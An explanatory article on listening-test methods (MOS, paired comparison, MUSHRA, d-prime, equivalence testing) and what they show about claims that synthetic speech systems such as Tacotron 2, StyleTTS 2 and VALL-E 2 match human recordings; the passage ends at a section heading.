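# What listening-test methodology reveals about claims that AI matches human performance

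## What is a listening test, and what can "as good as a human" mean in one?

A listening test is an experiment in which people hear samples of sound under controlled conditions and judge them. They may give each sample a mark, choose between two samples, or say whether they noticed a difference. Telephone and broadcast engineers developed most of the standard forms to learn how much their equipment degraded speech and music. Developers of AI systems now use similar tests to compare a machine's output with a person's. When the two get equal marks, or listeners cannot tell which is which, a developer may make a parity claim, which is a claim that an AI system's output is as good as human output or that people cannot tell them apart. The human recordings, translations or other work used for comparison are called the human baseline.

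Listening-test methods apply most directly to synthetic speech, because the output is sound. Claims that AI matches humans at translation, writing, music and professional work are also based on people's ratings.

### Where the tests come from

Much of the written method for listening tests comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which was founded in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union and is now a United Nations agency. *Exploring the impact of WTSA-24* (Adolph, 2025) gives its membership as 194 states and more than a thousand companies, universities and other organisations. The ITU calls its standards Recommendations. Its Study Group 12 is responsible for those on telephone quality, and its radio sector publishes others for broadcast sound.

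Telephone engineers needed people as judges because instruments can measure how much noise a line adds, but not how much the noise spoils a conversation. They also needed standard procedures so that results from different laboratories could be compared. ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), known to engineers as P.800, sets out the telephone procedures and is still in force. Broadcasters faced a harder version of the problem when digital sound arrived. A codec, the software that compresses audio for transmission, saves capacity by discarding the parts of a sound that people should be unable to hear. Conventional measurements detect the loss but not whether anyone can hear it.

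Sensory science, the testing of foods and other products on panels of people, treats whether people notice a difference and whether they like a product as much as separate questions, since a taster can notice a change and not mind it. Suppose a dairy changes its vanilla supplier. To learn whether anyone notices, it can run a triangle test, in which each taster gets three cups, two with one recipe and one with the other, and picks the odd one out. Guessing gives one right answer in three. To learn whether people like the new recipe as much, the dairy asks other tasters for a rating, often on a nine-point scale from extreme dislike to extreme liking. Audio engineers also know this scale, which a FORCE Technology tutorial on audio evaluation presents alongside ITU's.

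### How one trial runs

In the simplest design, a listener hears one clip with nothing to compare it to and rates it as excellent, good, fair, poor or bad. The next clip often comes from a different system. The experimenter converts the ratings to numbers from 5 down to 1 and averages each system's ratings over all listeners and clips. This average is the mean opinion score, or MOS. If five listeners give a voice 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4, its MOS is 4.0. Speech researchers took the scale from telephony, but they commonly ask how natural a voice sounds, while telephone engineers ask about the quality of the line. A reported MOS therefore needs an explanation of what it measures. ITU's *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* (2016) separates scores for listening, talking and conversational quality, and separates scores given by people from scores estimated by a computer model. Since listeners judge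 each clip against their general idea of good speech, the method suits differences that a caller would notice unprompted, such as the difference between a crackling line and a clear one.

In a paired comparison, the listener judges two samples against each other. ITU's *General methods for the subjective assessment of sound quality* (2019) describes a sequence in which the listener hears sample 1, then sample 2, then both again, with a pause of a second or less within each pair and a slightly longer one between the pairs. Excerpts should last no more than 15 to 20 seconds, because short-term memory for sound is limited, and the order of the two systems is random. The listener then rates which sample is better and by how much, on a seven-point scale from −3 (much worse) through 0 (the same) to +3 (much better). The average rating is the comparison score, and a score of zero means no overall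 preference.

Paired tests can pick up smaller differences than single ratings. Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A review on subjective and objective evaluation of synthetic speech*, attribute this to human hearing, which is better at comparing sounds than at judging them in isolation. They describe a 2002 study that evaluated six commercial speech synthesizers with both a simple paired test and a battery of rating scales. Both ranked the systems almost identically, but the paired test gave less variable results and found more significant differences with the same number of listeners. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems.

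Broadcasters tried the telephone methods on music and other programme material, but no single method gave them an absolute scale, a comparison with the original, and precise results from a panel of reasonable size. ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) describes an alternative called MUSHRA (multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor). In each trial, the listener sees a row of sliders on a screen, one for each version of the same excerpt of about ten seconds. A labelled button plays the original. The versions to be scored are the outputs of the systems under test, an unlabelled copy of the original (the hidden reference) and at least two deliberately dulled versions (the anchors). One anchor contains almost no sound above 3.5 kilohertz, which makes it about as dull as an old telephone call, and the other stops at about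 7 kilohertz. The listener switches among the versions at will, usually sorts them roughly by quality, and then gives each a score from 0 to 100.

In an example from AudioLabs Erlangen's *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation*, eight listeners rated the hidden reference near 100, the anchors at about 25 and 50, and the test systems between 40 and 92. The anchors help listeners use the scale consistently, though the choice of anchors can also shift the scores. MUSHRA suits medium and large faults, which everyone can hear but which are hard to rank by severity. The ITU expects scores between 20 and 80 and warns that a test may be invalid if most scores are above 80.

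ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), or BS.1116, sets out a stricter procedure for defects that listeners would miss without rigorous control of the experiment. The listener has three buttons. Button A always plays the original. One of B and C plays the original again and the other plays the processed version, and neither the listener nor the person running the session knows which. The listener grades B and C against A, to one decimal place, from 5.0 (imperceptible difference) to 1.0 (very annoying). Exactly one of them must get 5.0, so a listener who hears no difference has to guess which is the original.

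The analyst then subtracts the hidden original's grade from the processed version's. Suppose a listener gives B 5.0 and C 4.2. If C was the processed version, the difference is −0.8, and the listener identified it correctly. If C was the original, the difference is +0.8, and the listener got it wrong. A listener who is only guessing will produce both positive and negative differences, which average close to zero. ITU requires expert listeners, who train for up to three hours on the excerpts they will grade. They work in sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, with rests at least as long. The excerpts must be critical material, meaning items that put the system under the most strain. Even then, ITU accepts a finding of "no difference" only with evidence that the test could have exposed one.

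In the last method, listeners hear a clip and answer "human or machine?" Their answers don't measure how good the clip is or how serious its faults are. The method can be very sensitive, since one odd breath may reveal that a voice is a machine's, or quite insensitive, since a listener may hear something strange and attribute it to the speaker.

### Four meanings of parity

A developer who reports parity may have found that the machine and the human baseline received the same average score, that listeners who heard them side by side showed no preference, that listeners failed to tell the machine's samples from the human ones, or that the people who need the output got as much use from the machine's version as from a person's.

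Suppose a pharmacy replaces the recorded pharmacist on its dosage instruction phone line with a synthetic voice. Test listeners rate clips one at a time, and both voices score 4.3. When they hear the clips in pairs, they prefer neither voice. But when asked which voice is the machine, they nearly always get it right, because the synthetic voice never pauses for breath. The system therefore meets two of the standards and fails a third. The pharmacy may not care about the missing breaths, since callers only need the dosage instructions. It would care a good deal if older callers heard "fifteen" as "fifty", but none of the three tests checked for that.

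Equal scores also don't always mean that listeners have no preference. The ITU cautions that comparison ratings are not in general equivalent to the difference between two separate ratings. A listener may give two voices a 4 ("good") when rating them separately but prefer the same one every time when hearing them together, because "good" covers a wide range of quality. A comparison score of zero doesn't mean that the samples sound alike, either. If half the panel prefers the machine by two steps and the other half prefers the human by two steps, the average is zero even though everyone heard a clear difference.

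"Cannot tell them apart" is also ambiguous. In a codec test, it means that listeners cannot distinguish a copy from its original, and the ITU instructs them to treat any difference as a fault, even if they prefer the altered version. That rule suits codecs, which are meant to return the sound unchanged, but a synthetic voice usually has no original to match. Even two recordings of one actor reading the same sentence differ enough for a careful listener to distinguish them. For speech, the useful question is therefore whether listeners can tell which samples came from a machine, and a system can pass that test while sounding plainly different from the recording beside it. MUSHRA is limited for the same reason, because its listeners expect the reference to be at the top of the scale, which leaves little room to show that people prefer a machine voice to the human one. A paired comparison can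 show this because its scale runs in both directions.

Speech researchers have studied usefulness the longest, but it figures least in claims of human parity. Cooper and colleagues recount that in the 1980s evaluators mostly asked whether listeners could make out the words. In one demanding test, people write down grammatical nonsense sentences as they hear them, so they cannot use context to guess the words. A 1980 evaluation of MITalk, an early synthesizer that built speech from rules, went further and tested comprehension. Listeners heard narrative passages and answered multiple-choice questions, and researchers compared their results with those of people who heard a natural voice or read the text. The comprehension test did not separate synthetic from natural speech, even though few people at the time would have mistaken a synthesizer for a person.

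The machine may really have been as useful as a human reader for following a story, but Cooper and colleagues think it more likely that the test was too blunt to show differences that existed. Field trials, in which people use the voice for its intended job, would give better evidence, but a 1990 survey they cite found such trials relatively uncommon. Sound quality has since improved, and by 2024, according to their review, many commercial systems produced speech that listeners could not always identify as computer-generated.

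### Scoring "human or machine?"

Reports of human-or-machine tests often give one number, the human fooling rate, which is the share of machine-made samples that listeners judge to be human. A rate of 60% is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on how ready the listeners are to say "human" about anything. The same samples would get a higher rate from a trusting panel that passes most clips of every kind than from a suspicious panel that rejects many genuine recordings.

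Psychologists who study detection separate the two things with a measure called d-prime:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the proportion of human samples that listeners call human, and F, the human fooling rate, is the proportion of machine samples that they call human. The function z converts a proportion into the point on the bell-shaped normal curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

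Suppose a trusting panel hears 100 human clips and 100 machine clips, and calls 80 of the human clips and 60 of the machine clips human. Then z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.60) is 0.25, so d′ is 0.59. A second panel has read about voice fraud and is more suspicious. It calls only 40 of the same human clips and 20 of the machine clips human. Here z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is also 0.59. The fooling rate is 60% for the first panel and 20% for the second, yet both were equally good at telling the clips apart, and each judged 120 of the 200 clips correctly.

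The benchmark for the machine is therefore the rate at which the same listeners judge real people to be human. If the trusting panel had called 80 of the machine clips human, d′ would have been zero. A fooling rate of 50% indicates chance performance, a d′ of zero, only if listeners also accept just half of the human recordings. If they accept 90% of them, d′ is about 1.28, and the machine is fairly easy to detect.

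d′ can also fall below zero, when listeners call machine clips human more often than they do real recordings. This means they hear a difference but attach the labels the wrong way round, perhaps because they expect a human voice to sound more polished than ordinary people do. A clearly negative d′ is therefore evidence against the claim that people cannot tell the two apart, though a developer might present it as better than parity.

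## Which speech systems were said to match human recordings, and what happened when they were tested another way?

Developers have reported synthetic voices close to the human level since at least 2017. At first, their evidence was that listeners rating samples one at a time scored the two nearly equally. Later, it was a near tie or a win for the synthetic voice in paired comparisons. Several of these results weakened when researchers, in the earliest case the developers themselves, asked listeners a different question.

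### Tacotron 2

*Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) introduced Tacotron 2, a Google text-to-speech (TTS) system. One neural network converts text into a spectrogram, a chart of how much sound there is at each frequency over time, and another converts the spectrogram into audio. The researchers trained the system on 24.6 hours of recordings by one professional speaker, then had it read 100 sentences that the speaker had also recorded but that were kept out of the training data. At least eight raters scored each clip from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Tacotron 2's mean opinion score (MOS) was 4.53 and the speaker's was 4.58, with margins of error between 0.05 and 0.07. The researchers called the two comparable.

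Raters also compared the system's speech directly with human recordings, giving 800 ratings of 100 items on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was −0.27 ± 0.16, a small but statistically significant preference for the human. In their comments, raters attributed this mainly to occasional mispronunciations, which are easier to overlook in a clip heard alone.

The score also depended on the text. On a different set of 100 sentences, the MOS was 4.35. Shen and colleagues reviewed those clips themselves and found mispronunciations in six and unnatural rhythm, pitch or emphasis in 23. On 37 news headlines, the MOS was 4.15, and the system had difficulty with some names. They noted that the sentences in the main test shared common words and patterns with the training data, which could have inflated the main test's score.

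Later papers often give Tacotron 2 a much lower score. *A Linguistically Motivated Analysis of Intonational Phrasing in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2025) lists it at 3.52 and adds that the original 4.53 does not hold on LJSpeech, a public collection of audiobook clips by a single narrator. The 3.52 also appears in *Flowtron* (2020), whose developers built their own version of Tacotron 2, trained it on several speakers and asked online raters how pleasant it sounded. The same table lists real recordings at 4.27, but the Flowtron team took that number from an earlier paper. Because the build, training data and raters all differed, the one-point drop reveals little about Google's original system.

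WellSaid Labs, which sells synthetic voices, also based a parity claim on single ratings. It says that it reached human parity on MOS in June 2020 and has kept it since. The company asks listeners from the region of a voice's accent how natural, "i.e. human-sounding", a clip is, and compares each synthetic voice with the actor behind it. Its account gives neither the scores nor the number of listeners. The company calls MOS a blunt tool and expects parity would be harder to reach if listeners heard an actor and a machine respond to the same prompt in context.

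### A statistical definition of human-level quality

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *NaturalSpeech*, tried to settle what "human-level" should mean. By their definition, a system reaches human-level quality on a test set if there is no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of its speech and those of the matching human recordings. They considered MOS too insensitive for the purpose and called for paired comparisons, with at least 50 sentences and more than 20 native speakers judging each. The average comparison score has to be close to zero, and the p-value has to be above 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none.)

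The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, first applied this to four existing systems on LJSpeech, with 20 judges for each of 50 sentences. The strongest system, VITS, had an MOS of 4.49 against 4.52 for the recordings, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). When judges compared VITS with the recordings in pairs under the same listening conditions, it scored −0.19 (p = 0.0003). Like Tacotron 2, VITS was clearly worse than the narrator in direct comparison despite matching her on MOS.

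Tan and colleagues' own system, NaturalSpeech, then passed both tests. It scored 4.56 against 4.58 for the human recordings in single ratings and −0.01 in pairs, with p-values of about 0.7. They limited the claim to this one collection of recordings and said they did not mean the system could surpass or replace people. Their definition has a weakness, since a test too small to detect a difference would also satisfy it. But they made the comparison harder for their system by letting judges exclude recordings in which the narrator's rhythm was strange. With those recordings included, NaturalSpeech scored 0.09 higher than the narrator.

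### Scores above the recordings

By 2023 developers were reporting scores higher than those of real people, partly because the systems had begun to work differently. King (2025) explains in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that written text does not determine how a sentence is spoken. A speaker may stress any one of the three words in "I like apples". A system that learns the average of those readings produces something that no person would say. Newer systems pick one reading at random from the range that people use, which sounds more natural but makes the systems less predictable.

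Developers can get round the unpredictability by generating several versions and keeping the better ones. *NaturalSpeech 2* (2023) did this with a model that scores speech automatically. Listeners then compared the selected clips with human recordings, each a single take, from two public collections. The system was level with LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings (0.04 behind), and 0.30 ahead of VCTK, in which more than a hundred English speakers with a range of accents read short texts.

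*StyleTTS 2* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2023), from Columbia University, reported the best-known win over human recordings. American raters on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judged 80 sentences per test, with five to ten raters for each set of clips. On the LJSpeech dataset, clips rated individually scored almost the same, 3.83 for the machine and 3.81 for the narrator. When raters compared clips in pairs, they preferred the machine by 0.28 points on a scale from −6 to +6 (p = 0.021). If listeners spread their answers in proportion, that corresponds to about 0.14 on the usual scale, which is half as wide.

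Li and colleagues suspected that the LJSpeech recordings contributed to the result. The dataset consists of fragments cut from audiobooks, and an intonation that made sense in the middle of a chapter can sound odd in isolation. On VCTK, whose recordings are not excerpts from a story, their system and the human speakers scored about the same (−0.02). The researchers also suggested that listeners may mark down the natural variability of human speech when comparing it with more uniform synthetic speech.

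The StyleTTS 2 results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. LJSpeech recordings averaged 4.58 in the NaturalSpeech test and 3.81 in the StyleTTS 2 test, though the narrator is the same. StyleTTS 2 also beat NaturalSpeech by 1.07. If comparison scores added up, NaturalSpeech would be about 0.8 below the human recordings on the wider scale, yet its own developers had found it level with them. Preferences need not add up, and the two tests used different raters and clips. Even so, the two papers give quite different impressions of how good NaturalSpeech was.

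VALL-E 2 clones an unfamiliar voice from a few seconds of speech. In *VALL-E 2*, Microsoft researchers Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) called it the first such system to achieve human parity, meaning that its speech beat the original recordings on three measures: how accurately a speech recogniser could transcribe it, how natural it sounded in paired comparisons, and how much it sounded like the person. The listeners were twenty native speakers of American English.

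On 40 LibriSpeech speakers, the comparison score was +0.033. Chen and colleagues give no margin of error for it. If every listener rated every pair, they had 800 ratings, as many as in the Tacotron 2 comparison, where the margin was 0.16. A similar margin here would be much larger than the 0.033 lead. Listeners also rated how closely each clip resembled the voice in the sample, and the clone scored 4.61 while another real recording of the same person scored 4.13. A clone can copy the mood and room acoustics of the sample as well as the voice, so it may resemble that clip more than another recording of the speaker does.

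On 60 VCTK speakers, VALL-E 2 was rated higher than the recordings by 0.08 to 0.22, depending on the version and the length of the sample. But the original VALL-E was also rated higher, by 0.03 to 0.14, so the recordings were probably not a demanding standard. The real speakers did better on similarity with longer samples. Given ten seconds of speech, the main version of VALL-E 2 scored 3.95 and the real speakers 4.74. Microsoft had no plans to release the system, which made an outside check difficult.

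### The human fooling rate study

Outsiders could test other systems for which similar claims had been made. In *The State Of TTS*, Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025) asked listeners only whether each clip came from a person or a machine. They recruited 135 native English speakers, aged 18 to 60 and born and living in the United States, through the online panel Prolific, and collected more than 30,300 ratings for about £3,400. In each experiment, at least 30 people rated every system on 30 sentences. The researchers told listeners to wear headphones in a quiet room, hear each clip to the end, and listen for features such as a robotic or compressed sound, flat delivery and odd pauses.

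The study covered seven systems that imitate a voice from a sample. Anyone can download five of them, and the other two, ElevenLabs and PlayHT, are commercial. Varadhan and colleagues first tested the downloadable systems on three collections of read speech, LJSpeech, LibriTTS and LibriSpeech. They then tested all seven on Expresso, in which professional actors speak in a natural conversational style, and also ran a MUSHRA test on that material. The table shows the percentage of clips that listeners judged to be human, the MUSHRA scores, and d′ calculated from the Expresso percentages.

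| | LJSpeech | LibriTTS | LibriSpeech | Expresso | MUSHRA (Expresso) | d′ (Expresso) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 78.3 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 | – |
| PlayHT | – | – | – | 71.5 | 85.4 | −0.02 |
| ElevenLabs | – | – | – | 69.9 | 80.4 | 0.02 |
| F5-TTS | 49.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 | 50.3 | 70.8 | 0.54 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 41.0 | 31.3 | 41.7 | 44.6 | 68.2 | 0.68 |
| XTTS | 59.3 | 41.3 | 38.0 | 41.8 | 76.6 | 0.75 |
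| StyleTTS 2 | 61.3 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 38.6 | 71.2 | 0.83 |
| VoiceCraft | 37.3 | 28.3 | 31.0 | 30.5 | 49.0 | 1.05 |

StyleTTS 2, which had scored 0.28 higher than the LJSpeech narrator, passed as human in 61% of trials on the same collection, while the real narrator passed in 78%. The margins of error were about three points, so chance does not explain the gap. Since z(0.783) is 0.78 and z(0.613) is 0.29, d′, a measure of how well listeners told the two apart, is about 0.5. In a test with equal numbers of human and machine clips, these listeners would have been right about 59% of the time, against 50% from guessing. StyleTTS 2 had also been trained on LJSpeech. On LibriSpeech, which was not in its training data, it passed in only 46% of trials. The developers of F5-TTS had reported a lead of 0.31 over human recordings on another English test set, but across the three collections the system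 passed in 47% of trials, against 74% for the recordings.

All these d′ values are approximate because they come from percentages pooled over many listeners. Pooling usually makes d′ too small when some listeners are more suspicious than others. Together, the trusting and suspicious panels from the earlier example would accept 60% of the human clips and 40% of the machine clips, which gives a d′ of 0.51 instead of 0.59.

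A system can win a paired comparison but fail to pass as human, because a listener may prefer the smoother or livelier clip and still suspect a machine. Similarly, in a single study, XTTS outscored the human recordings on MUSHRA (76.6 to 74.8) but passed as human in only 42% of trials, compared with 71% for the recordings (a d′ of about 0.75).

Varadhan and colleagues attribute such results to "reference-matching bias", where MUSHRA listeners reward likeness to the reference and overlook signs of synthesis. That may be part of it, but listeners who rewarded likeness should have scored the human recording itself near 100, and its actual score was 74.8. It seems more likely that many listeners ignored the reference and rated how pleasant or clear each clip sounded.

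### What gave the machines away

Fifteen raters listened to clips of one Expresso voice and marked their reasons for suspecting a machine, from a list of nine. For the downloadable systems, the most common reason was a digital quality in the voice, marked in 36% of cases, followed by unnatural pauses (23%), flat delivery (21%) and unnatural pitch (17%). Raters marked mispronunciations, the main complaint about Tacotron 2, in 10% of cases. They had far fewer complaints about the commercial systems, marking digital quality in 9% of cases and unnatural pauses in 7%, close to the 7% and 4% for real recordings.

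Those complaints about real people help explain why no set of human recordings passed every time. Listeners called between 22% and 29% of them machine-made. Varadhan and colleagues point to flaws in the recordings and differences in speaking style. A poor microphone or heavy compression can make a real voice sound digital, and some people do read in a monotone. The task must also have added to the errors. Listeners knew that some voices were machines and had a list of flaws to look for, so an awkward pause they would ignore in a phone call became a reason for suspicion.

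Varadhan and colleagues also argue that dull recordings are too easy to match. Much of the material in common use is narration with little variation in tone, which a system can match without being able to produce expressive speech. They recommend benchmarks on which the human recordings themselves pass at a high rate. Their figures only partly support the argument about dull recordings. StyleTTS 2 fell from 61% on LJSpeech to 39% on Expresso, and XTTS from 59% to 42%, but F5-TTS and GPT-SoVITS did slightly better on Expresso than their average on narration. The Expresso actors passed no more often than the LibriSpeech readers. The best of the four collections by the recommended criterion would be LJSpeech, on which StyleTTS 2 had claimed its win. The tests in which machines beat the recordings on naturalness are better evidence that the recordings are too easy to match, since a recording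 that loses such a comparison is probably a weak example of natural speech.

### Two readings of the study

The study shows that developers overstated how closely the downloadable systems matched human recordings. None of the systems came within 15 points of the human recordings on any collection. Further training on about 40 hours of Expresso speech raised VoiceCraft from 31% to 43%, but F5-TTS only from 50% to 52%, a gain within the margin of error.

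The two commercial systems did reach parity on this test. PlayHT passed as human slightly more often than the actors and ElevenLabs slightly less often, and d′ was about zero for both. Careless listeners who called most clips human could also produce a d′ of zero, but these listeners detected all five downloadable systems on the same material, which makes the commercial systems' result much more convincing than a tie alone. The result still rests on two voices, and the margins of about four points allow for a small difference in either direction.

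The study does not establish why the commercial systems did better. Varadhan and colleagues suggest that specialised training and private collections of high-quality speech may have helped. This is consistent with King's survey, which concludes that how current systems behave probably depends more on their data than on the type of model.

### Voice clones in 2025 and 2026

Psychologists and security researchers also study voice clones because of their use in fraud. A criminal who clones a relative's voice needs the victim to believe both that a person is speaking and that the speaker is that relative. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested these beliefs separately. Participants judged a clone and the real voice to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified an AI voice as AI about 60% of the time.

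The 60% implies that listeners took about 40% of the AI voices for human, well below the 70% for the commercial systems in the study by Varadhan and colleagues, but these listeners may have been more inclined to call any voice AI. If they had also called 60% of the real voices AI, they would have had no ability to tell real voices from AI ones. If they had called only 10% of the real voices AI, their d′ would have been about 1.5.

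Some researchers have tested whether voice clones are hyperrealistic, meaning that listeners take them for human more often than they do real voices, which would give a d′ below zero. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that the clones were convincing but had no advantage over real speakers.

By 2026, some researchers were testing whether people can learn to hear the difference between AI and human voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), listeners could not tell the two apart, and brief training did not improve their answers. After training, however, their brain responses began to register subtle acoustic differences between the voices. The researchers hope that more specialised training could teach people to use those differences. Practice in spotting other kinds of fake may not help much, since *Human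 detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) reports that skill at detecting AI-generated faces does not predict skill at detecting AI-generated voices.

King, who has led the field's annual Blizzard Challenge evaluations since 2007, revised his survey in November 2026. He describes decades of steady improvement in naturalness, followed by a step change, because synthetic speech may now lead listeners to believe that they are hearing a person. He also describes the newest systems as less stable than the older ones. Such a system can produce many clips that pass as human and an occasional one that plainly does not, and that failure would barely change an average over a few dozen sentences.

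## When does finding no difference show that there is none?

Developers who compare a synthetic voice with a human one usually run an ordinary significance test, which starts by assuming that the two are equally good. If the p-value is low, they reject that assumption and report a difference. If it is high, they keep the assumption, but only because the ratings didn't provide enough evidence to reject it.

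Suppose listeners prefer the human voice by an average of 0.2 points on the comparison scale from −3 to +3, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. With 1,000 independent ratings, the random error in the average is about 0.05, and the developer will detect the preference about 99% of the time. With 50 ratings, the random error is about 0.21, and the developer will miss the preference about 84% of the time. Careless listening also makes a real preference easier to miss, because people who click at random or play the clips through a laptop speaker on a train pull the average towards zero and add noise.

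*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, therefore warns that a non-significant result is equally consistent with the methods being equivalent and with the test being too weak. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) ask reviewers of speech papers to be cautious about claims of equivalence based on such a result, and to check that the test was rigorous enough to support them. Difficult sentences, for example, can reveal differences that easy ones do not. Tan and colleagues attached minimum numbers of judges and sentences to their definition of human-level quality. These minimums protect against very small panels, but not against inattentive judges.

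### Planting faults for listeners to find

BS.1116 is the ITU's broadcast standard for testing very small defects. Before anyone accepts a finding of no difference, it requires the experimenter to show, with data and statistics, that the result did not come from badly chosen audio or another weakness in the experiment.

When every system under test sounds perfect, the experimenter can check whether listeners are able to hear faults by including anchors, which are versions with defects that earlier research has shown experts can hear and untrained listeners cannot. The experimenter scatters the anchors unpredictably among the other trials or runs them as a separate test. A listener has detected the defects if they grade the anchors, on average, clearly below the hidden originals.

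If every listener catches the anchors, ITU takes this as evidence that the listeners were skilled enough and that nothing else in the experiment hid small faults. If they then hear no difference in the other trials, that is evidence that the systems are "transparent", meaning the processing is inaudible, at least for the items played. If any listener misses the anchors, that listener lacked the skill, something in the experiment masked the faults, or both. The test then can't show whether the systems are transparent. ITU tells the experimenter to run it again, replacing the listeners who failed and making any other changes that might increase its sensitivity.

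The check is useful only if the anchors are subtle. If the planted fault is obvious, everyone will catch it, and the experimenter will learn almost nothing about how well they can hear small faults. The ITU therefore advises leaving the easiest items out when calculating a listener's skill, for instance those that the panel as a whole marked down by two to four points. Items on which nobody can hear a fault distort the calculation the other way, making skilled listeners look as if they were guessing.

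In Varadhan and colleagues' study of human fooling rates, the downloadable systems served much like planted faults for the commercial ones. The best of them passed as human in half of its trials, so it was not easy to detect. ITU's rule is stricter because it applies to each listener rather than to the panel's average, which can hide a few people who were guessing throughout.

Planted faults show that a panel could have heard a fault as large as the anchor, but not how large a difference the panel might still have missed. Food scientists have worked on this problem.

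### The triangle test and the advantage of a weak panel

Food companies that want to change an ingredient without customers noticing often use the triangle test, the odd-one-out task with three cups described earlier. The organiser uses all six possible serving orders equally often. Tasters don't need to be told what to look for, and the organiser only needs to know which recipe was in which cup to mark each answer right or wrong.

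The usual way to interpret the score is to imagine that some tasters can always tell the recipes apart and that everyone else guesses, with one chance in three of being right. If p_d is the proportion who can tell, the proportion of right answers is

p_c = p_d + (1 − p_d)/3

If 10% of listeners can tell the difference, they give 10 right answers in every 100. The other 90 listeners guess and get 30 right, so 40% of answers are right.

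For years, published guidance recommended showing that two recipes are similar by a method sensory scientists call the power approach. The company first sets the largest proportion of people it would accept being able to tell the recipes apart. It then recruits enough tasters that a difference of that size would very probably produce a significant result. If the result is not significant, the company declares the recipes similar. For example, a company that can tolerate 30% recruits 54 tasters. Guessing would give 18 right answers on average, and 23 or more would count as a significant difference. If 30% of people could tell the recipes apart, about 29 answers would be right on average, and a total below 23 would be rare. The company therefore treats 22 or fewer as proof of similarity.

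Now suppose that only 10% of people can tell the products apart, well within what the company can tolerate. A good test should usually confirm that the products are similar, and should do so more reliably with a larger panel. Castura (2010), in *Best practices in sensory equivalence testing*, simulated this case and found that the power approach was less likely to confirm similarity with a larger panel. The probability was 0.60 with 54 tasters and 0.03 with 540. The same happened with the duo-trio test, in which tasters pick which of two samples matches a reference. There the probability was 0.63 with 96 tasters and 0.03 with 960.

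This happens because the cut-off in effect tests whether the difference is zero. With 540 tasters, guessing gives 180 right answers on average, and about 195 are enough for a significant difference. If 10% of tasters can taste the difference, the average is 216. The larger panel has then correctly detected that a few people can taste a difference, but the company has to call the products dissimilar, even though it had decided in advance to accept a difference three times as large.

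Castura was following a simulation by Bi, who argued in *Similarity testing in sensory and consumer research* (2005) that a test built on the assumption of no difference is unsuitable for showing similarity. Bi's figures for the same example were 0.49 and 0.02. The difference between 0.49 and Castura's 0.60 is almost exactly the probability of getting 22 right answers, so the two simulations probably set the cut-off one answer apart.

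Small changes in attendance can also change the verdict. *Equivalence Tests and Non-inferiority Tests for Sensory Applications*, a set of slides by Castura, describes a hypothetical company that plans for 25 tasters. If three fail to turn up and 10 of the remaining 22 answer correctly, the company declares the products similar. If all 25 come and 12 are right, or if 28 come and 13 are right, it declares them different. The share of right answers hardly changes (45%, 48% and 46%), but a smaller turnout makes a verdict of "similar" more likely.

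### Turning the question round

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the products differ by at least a margin the company fixed in advance. The company can claim similarity only if the answers rule out a difference that large. In the example with 54 tasters and a margin of 30%, the cut-off is still 22 right answers, because the company chose the size of its panel to make a difference of 30% hard to miss. With 540 tasters, however, the cut-off rises to 268. If 10% of people can tell the products apart, the average is 216 right answers, so the company will confirm similarity almost every time.

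The table gives the probability that the company declares the products similar, for a slightly larger panel and the same 30% margin. The power-approach figures come from Castura's simulations, and those for the equivalence test follow from the binomial distribution. With 66 tasters, the two methods have the same cut-off, so one column covers both.

| People who can really tell | Either method, 66 tasters | Power approach, 660 tasters | Equivalence test, 660 tasters |
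|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.41 | over 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.02 | over 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under the equivalence test, developers can't get a bad product through by using a small panel, and those with a good product benefit from a bigger one.

For ratings, the analyst usually runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the machine is worse than the human by the margin or more, and the other to rule out that it is better by the margin or more. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The confidence level is 90% because each test allows a 5% risk of error at its own end of the interval.

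*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives a worked example, though it compares two AI models, a small one and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. On a five-point scale, the small model scored 0.115 higher, with a standard error of 0.069. The confidence interval is 0.115 ± 1.645 × 0.069, or +0.002 to +0.229, which fits inside the paper's equivalence margin of ±0.25. The interval is also just above zero, so raters probably favoured the small model slightly. As Castura points out, two products can be different and still equivalent if the difference is too small to matter.

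An equivalence test protects against a panel that is too small, but a study still needs planted faults, or something like them, to detect a panel that was not listening. Suppose 1,000 people compare a machine voice with a human one by clicking at random on the seven-point scale. Their average will be close to zero, and the 90% interval will extend only about 0.1 either side of it, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of ±0.25.

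### Are people either able to tell or guessing?

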